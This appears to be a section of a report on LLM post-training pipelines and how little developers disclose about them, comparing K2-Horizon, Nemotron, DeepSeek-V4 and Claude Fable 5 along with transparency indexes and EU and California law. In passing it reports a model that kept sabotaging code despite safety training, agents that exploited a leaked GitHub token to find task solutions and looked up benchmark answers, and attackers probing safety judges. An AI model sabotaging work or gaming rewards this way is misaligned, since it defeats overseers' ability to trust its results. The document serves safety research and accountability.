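Preference training was InstructGPT's last stage, and it updated the whole model. R1 partly kept this order but applied its preference rewards for only 400 steps. DeepSeek-V3.2 went back to a single reinforcement learning stage for reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences, because training them in sequence had made models forget earlier skills. In pipelines with specialist models, one teacher among many may cover preferences and safety. K2-Horizon ended with SFT aimed mainly at weaknesses in its skills.

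Putting preference and safety training last never guaranteed much, because training shapes behaviour mainly in situations like the ones it includes. When MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model chat-based safety training as a final stage, it behaved well in chat but kept sabotaging code. Including preference and safety training in agent training could work better than a brief correction afterwards. OpenAI says it now does something similar for its most capable models, applying its main alignment techniques in more stages of training. These techniques include reward models that detect unsafe behaviour across many tasks, and training models to be honest about their actions and limitations.

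Later training stages may weaken a model's earlier safety training. If Shenfeld and colleagues' result carries over from skills to safety, reinforcement learning should preserve more of that training than SFT on text from other models does. K2-Horizon has the less favourable order, with this kind of SFT coming later. Few laboratories publish safety tests from before and after each stage, so it is hard to say whether spreading safety training through the pipeline has made up for no longer putting it last.

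### Lapsed and doubtful assumptions

The assumptions that held in 2022 but have since failed need substitutes, because nobody can restore them without giving up long agent tasks or most of reinforcement learning. Returning to the old method would do little to support the doubtful assumptions. For example, a policy trained with InstructGPT's KL penalty could still learn a hack that the reference model used once in a thousand attempts.

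| Assumption | In 2022 | Now | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judged what earned reward | Roughly true, through a reward model | Weakened | Models wrote 64% of the prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2's agent tasks, and often the answers or checks |
| A person could check the whole output | True | Gone for long agent tasks, holds for short answers | Median software rollout of 93 minutes and 249 turns |
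| A penalty kept the model near a known reference | True, but doubtful as protection | Gone in many pipelines | Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon have no KL penalty; Shenfeld and colleagues tested only single tasks on small models |
| Post-training was small | True | Gone at the leading companies | Over 10% of pretraining cost for DeepSeek-V3.2; an estimated 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute |
| Post-training brought out existing behaviour | Plausible but untested | Weakened, still in dispute | Very different capability scores for GPT-4o and o3 at similar pretraining loss |
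| Written instructions defined the preferences | True | Holds at Anthropic and OpenAI | Claude's constitution and the Model Spec |
| Identifiable people supplied the preferences | Partly true | Weakened | Judge models and training data from other companies' models |
| Preference training came last | True, apart from an unexplained variant for customers | Gone in many pipelines | DeepSeek-V3.2's single mixed stage; K2-Horizon's final SFT |
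| Preference training shaped behaviour everywhere | Doubtful | Weakened | Chat training that left sabotage in place; safety as one specialist among many |

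## What the published reports leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to put more than half of their compute into post-training, but they publish little about how they do it. Most of what outsiders know about modern pipelines comes from DeepSeek, NVIDIA, Xiaomi and a few academic and non-profit groups. Even their reports leave out facts that matter for safety, such as which model graded the answers or where the finished model learned to refuse.

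### K2-Horizon's released artefacts

K2-Horizon is probably the fullest release of a large pipeline so far. It includes 380 checkpoints of its six models, covering every training stage, along with logs of 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data.

With material like this, researchers can trace a behaviour to the stage that caused it. The team did this for a fault in command-line tasks, where the agent kept sending interrupt commands to a terminal. The fault occurred in 12.9% of attempts before post-training, in 11.6% after reinforcement learning and merging, and in under 1% after SFT. The team found the likely cause in the training data. In the SFT examples for this kind of terminal, the agent waited in 70.1% of the turns that followed unchanged output. In a comparable part of the earlier training data, it waited in none of the 446 such turns. The same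 method would work for refusals and jailbreaks.

The team also separated the task score from the penalties for faulty tool calls. For the knowledge-work specialist, the reward that training maximised, which included these penalties, rose from 58.9% to 80.2%. The task score alone rose from 69.3% to 80.3%, so about half of the apparent gain came from avoiding penalties. The same run offers evidence on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. The share of tasks that the model failed in all 32 attempts fell from 9.3% to 1.9%, but most of the improvement came from more reliably solving tasks it could already solve sometimes.

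*K2-Horizon* also reports a mistake that few outsiders could have discovered. The team had put a GitHub access token in the training sandboxes so that agents could make more requests to the site. At first, the token also gave them access to the team's private repositories, where they could find solutions to their training tasks. The team doesn't say how many rollouts earned a reward this way.

### The disclosures compared

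The other three models in the table below are less open. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra with a detailed report and much of its data. DeepSeek released V4's parameters and a report on its methods. Anthropic released neither the parameters nor a training report for Claude Fable 5, so its entries come from the system card and the company's statements about its constitution.

| Item | K2-Horizon | Nemotron 3 Ultra | DeepSeek-V4 | Claude Fable 5 |
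|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of stages | Published | Published | Published in outline | Undisclosed |
| Sources of prompts | Mostly named, some from unnamed vendors | Mostly named | DeepSeek's researchers, possibly some users | Broad categories |
| Who or what judged | Named for scientific reasoning | Judge model released | The policy itself, taught by unnamed annotators | Partly Claude itself |
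| Rubrics and judge instructions | Code for creating tasks | Some datasets with rubrics | Not in its model documentation | Constitution only |
| RL environments | Training code and task pipelines | A simplified example | Not in its model documentation | Undisclosed |
| Compute | Logs and training times | Token counts for SFT | Not in its model documentation | Undisclosed |
| Safety data | No section on it | Size and method, but not who wrote the English responses | Not in its model documentation | Some methods, no amounts |
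| Intermediate checkpoints | 380 | Specialist teachers withheld | Not among its listed releases | None |

Safety data is the topic on which open releases add the least information. K2-Horizon has the most complete release, but its report has 19 subsections on mid-training and post-training data, and none has a heading that mentions safety. The safety chapter covers only tests. Yet the largest model refuses nearly all plainly harmful requests, and the chapter mentions "chat-level refusal training" in passing. The refusals may come from the models that wrote the SFT data, from public datasets, or from training that the team did not describe.

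### Gaps within the open releases

The K2-Horizon team released its pretraining data but not its finished post-training data, which it says anyone can regenerate with the published pipelines. A rerun would not give the same data, because language models generated much of it and their output would differ the next time. Other parts can't be regenerated at all, because some of the reasoning tasks came from outside vendors that the report doesn't name, and the team prepared 52,640 conversations from an internal collection of coding-agent sessions.

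*Nemotron 3 Ultra Training Recipe*, NVIDIA's guide for people who want to repeat its work, has a section headed "RL post-training is not fully replicated". The full pipeline distilled specialist teachers into the student over two rounds, but NVIDIA has released neither the teachers nor the checkpoint between the rounds. The guide instead shows a single round with a small group of teachers, as an example of how the steps fit together. Outsiders therefore can't run the prompt-injection tests on NVIDIA's safety teacher to see how much of its cautious behavior carried over to the final model.

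DeepSeek says far less about data. NVIDIA also hosts DeepSeek's model, and its catalogue page, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, lists the collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed". DeepSeek's own documentation has one paragraph on post-training data. In it, DeepSeek (2026) says that its research team produces question-and-answer pairs by hand or automatically, and that a small portion may be based on what users typed. The paragraph doesn't mention rewards, agent environments or safety. The document lists "Model dependencies" as "N/A", which presumably means that V4 is not a modified version of another model, but doesn't show whether any of the training data came from other companies' models.

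Such gaps are common among open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none included the description of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. K2-Horizon came out after that review. Some smaller developers do publish their data, including the Allen Institute and Marin, a project funded by a non-profit, which released a model called Snowball in October.

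*Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that the Snowball project tracked more than 100 post-trained versions of its model. The released version descends from a branching history of 14 models with 15 links between them, and most versions got worse on at least some tests. A report that lists only the stages that led to the released model leaves out the failed runs, where a safety researcher might learn the most.

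Feuer also says that little high-quality reinforcement learning data is public and that other new laboratories buy closed datasets from brokers, which is one reason so much of the data stays private. A laboratory that buys its tasks this way may have no right to publish them and may not know exactly who made them.

### What system cards say about training

System cards are the main public documents about closed models, but they mostly contain test results. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low instead of very low, partly because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. The executive summary covers tests of biological risk, hacking ability and harmful requests, but not how Anthropic trained the model.

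The "Training data and process" section of the June card for the previous version describes the data as "a proprietary mix of publicly available information", public and private datasets, and synthetic data (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reproduces the text). According to the card's table of contents, this section and the next one, on crowd workers, both start on page 12, so the account of training takes up less than a page. A news article, *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, lists the training data, training methods, number of parameters and architecture as undisclosed. The November card seems to have changed little. Mowshowitz (2026) calls its section on training "The Usual Model Training Summary" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

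OpenAI's o1 system card used similarly broad terms, describing the training data as a mix of public data, data from partnerships and custom datasets made in-house. A reader can't tell from this what share of the data people wrote, or which part was used after pretraining.

A closed developer can still reveal an important fact about training, as Google did when it described the accidental penalty on reasoning in its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. That disclosure is more useful to a safety researcher than a list of data sources would have been, but Google chose which run to describe, and outsiders can't check the others.

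### Safety questions that stay open

Google's accidental penalty showed why it matters whether a reward depends on the reasoning text, but the reports on K2-Horizon and Claude Fable 5 leave this partly or wholly unclear. For K2-Horizon, the programs that checked formatting instructions ignored the reasoning, the search judge looked at the submitted answer, and the knowledge-work judge inspected the finished files. For some other rewards, the report says only that a judge saw the "model response", which may or may not include the reasoning. The short account of Claude Fable 5's training data doesn't show whether any reward depended on the reasoning.

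Even a complete answer about K2-Horizon's own training would not cover DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, whose output it imitated in SFT.

A report may not identify every model whose judgements shaped the one it describes. *K2-Horizon* names OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the judge for scientific reasoning, but for the other specialists it mentions only a language model or "LLM judge". Other models also influenced the training through public datasets. The team processed 16.6 million examples from 30 such datasets, including several from NVIDIA and one of about 900,000 examples whose title suggests that Kimi K2.5 wrote them. NVIDIA's own data came largely from DeepSeek, GLM and other models. The team checked the structure and format of these examples, but not whether their content was correct.

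If researchers discover that a judge model is biased, knowing which models it graded lets them look for the same bias in those models. Otherwise, they would have to test each model from scratch.

**What safety training came after the last capability stage?** K2-Horizon apparently had none, since its report describes no safety stage after the final SFT. NVIDIA uses a safety teacher in the distillation near the end of its pipeline. DeepSeek-V4's pipeline also ends with distillation, but its documentation doesn't mention safety training. Anthropic doesn't publish the order of stages for Fable 5.

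Few developers report how often cheating earned a reward, though they could do so from their own logs. A training environment can have a serious loophole that its builders don't notice at first, as happened with the leaked GitHub token in K2-Horizon's sandboxes.

Missing compute figures are less serious for most of these questions. They matter mainly for judging how hard a developer optimised against a reward.

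### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic measure of disclosure is an annual index by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a fact that a company either discloses well enough or doesn't. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources that go into a model, including synthetic data, the instructions given to data workers, and compute. The rest cover the model itself and its use.

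The team contacted 23 companies. Seven of the 13 it scored wrote their own transparency reports. The team compiled reports for the other six with help from an AI agent, whose findings it checked by hand.

| Company or group | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Average of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba | 36 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
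| xAI | 14 |
| Midjourney | 14 |
| Average of all 13 | 41 |

The average was 58 in 2024. The drop overstates how much companies changed, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies that scored poorly. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop. But some companies did become more secretive. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, and AI21 Labs stopped publishing the compute and energy figures it had given a year earlier.

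Developers that release a model's parameters aren't always open about how they made it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish parameters, but they finished in the bottom half of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. OpenAI and Google scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

The scores are a year old and concern earlier models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers DeepSeek-R1, Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, among others, but not NVIDIA or the institute behind K2-Horizon. The total out of 100 also gives no special weight to the facts that matter most for safety. A company could gain points for disclosing its energy use and usage policy without saying whether it had ever rewarded a model's reasoning.

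### What the law requires

Laws in the European Union and California now require some disclosure, though they keep the most useful details about post-training away from the public.

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Under Annex XI, providers must document the training methods, the main design choices, what the model is designed to optimise for, where the data came from, and the compute used. For the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, they must also describe alignment and fine-tuning. A good description of what the model optimises for could reveal whether the reasoning affected the reward. But providers have to share this documentation only with the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and only on request.

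The standard form that accompanies the EU's voluntary Code of Practice lists the training process as information for the AI Office, and companies that build products on a model get a shorter version without it. The headings in DeepSeek's V4 documentation closely match those in the form, but the document has no section on the training process.

The public gets a summary of the training data. The Commission's template for this summary covers both pretraining and post-training, and providers are asked to name the models on the market that generated their synthetic data. This could partly answer the question of inheritance, but a model that only supplied scores might not appear, since the template covers models that generated data.

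Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to enforce these duties with fines began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the data summary.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't require developers to disclose the order of training stages, the rewards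 or the judge models, so a system card like Anthropic's can meet its requirements with very little detail about training.

A second California law, AB 2013, took effect on the same day. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including those for fine-tuning, and to say whether they used synthetic data. Nearly all modern pipelines do, so that disclosure adds little information. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows much the same approach as SB 53.

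### The case for secrecy

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report contained the first prominent public use of the term "post-training", according to Lambert. It withheld the training method, citing competition and safety.

Developers have a commercial reason to withhold details of their post-training. It now accounts for much of the difference between models, and a rival who knew which tasks and rewards worked could avoid many expensive failures. Developers of closed models also fear direct copying. If Anthropic is right that DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against rubrics, published rubrics and judge instructions would make such copying easier.

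The developers that disclose the most tend to have less to lose. Snowball's developers estimate that the model is nine to fifteen months behind the best open models of its size. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, which have the three highest scores in the Index, sell mainly to businesses, which may demand to know where a product came from. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. IBM's score of 95 shows that openness can be commercially viable, but OpenAI might still lose something by disclosing as much.

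The argument for withholding details to prevent misuse is strongest for safety material. An attacker with a safety judge's exact instructions could look for wording that the judge lets through. Training environments also become less useful once they are public, because agents with internet access can look up the answers, as some of K2-Horizon's agents did on a benchmark.

Neither argument applies to everything companies withhold. An attacker or a rival would gain very little from knowing that a company never rewarded the reasoning text, or that safety training came before the last round of SFT. Naming a judge model reveals more, but far less than publishing its instructions. Developers could also publish refusal and prompt-injection results from before and after each stage without describing the stages in any detail.

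A company can give confidential access to information it doesn't publish to people who have no commercial use for it. IBM gives auditors and other outside parties access to its training data, according to Stanford HAI. The EU's documentation duty works the same way. SB 53 lets companies black out trade secrets in their published documents if they explain why and keep the full version for five years.

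Confidential disclosure has its own weaknesses. The public has to trust the auditor, and an auditor who sees only the finished model can't tell how training produced its behaviour. Anthropic reports that its conclusions about Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research were consistent with those of METR, an organisation that tests AI models. That is useful evidence about what the model can do, but an auditor would need the reward code and a sample of the rollouts to find out whether training had rewarded cheating. A regulator can ask for such records only if it knows they exist, and public reports like K2-Horizon's are the best guide to what to ask for.
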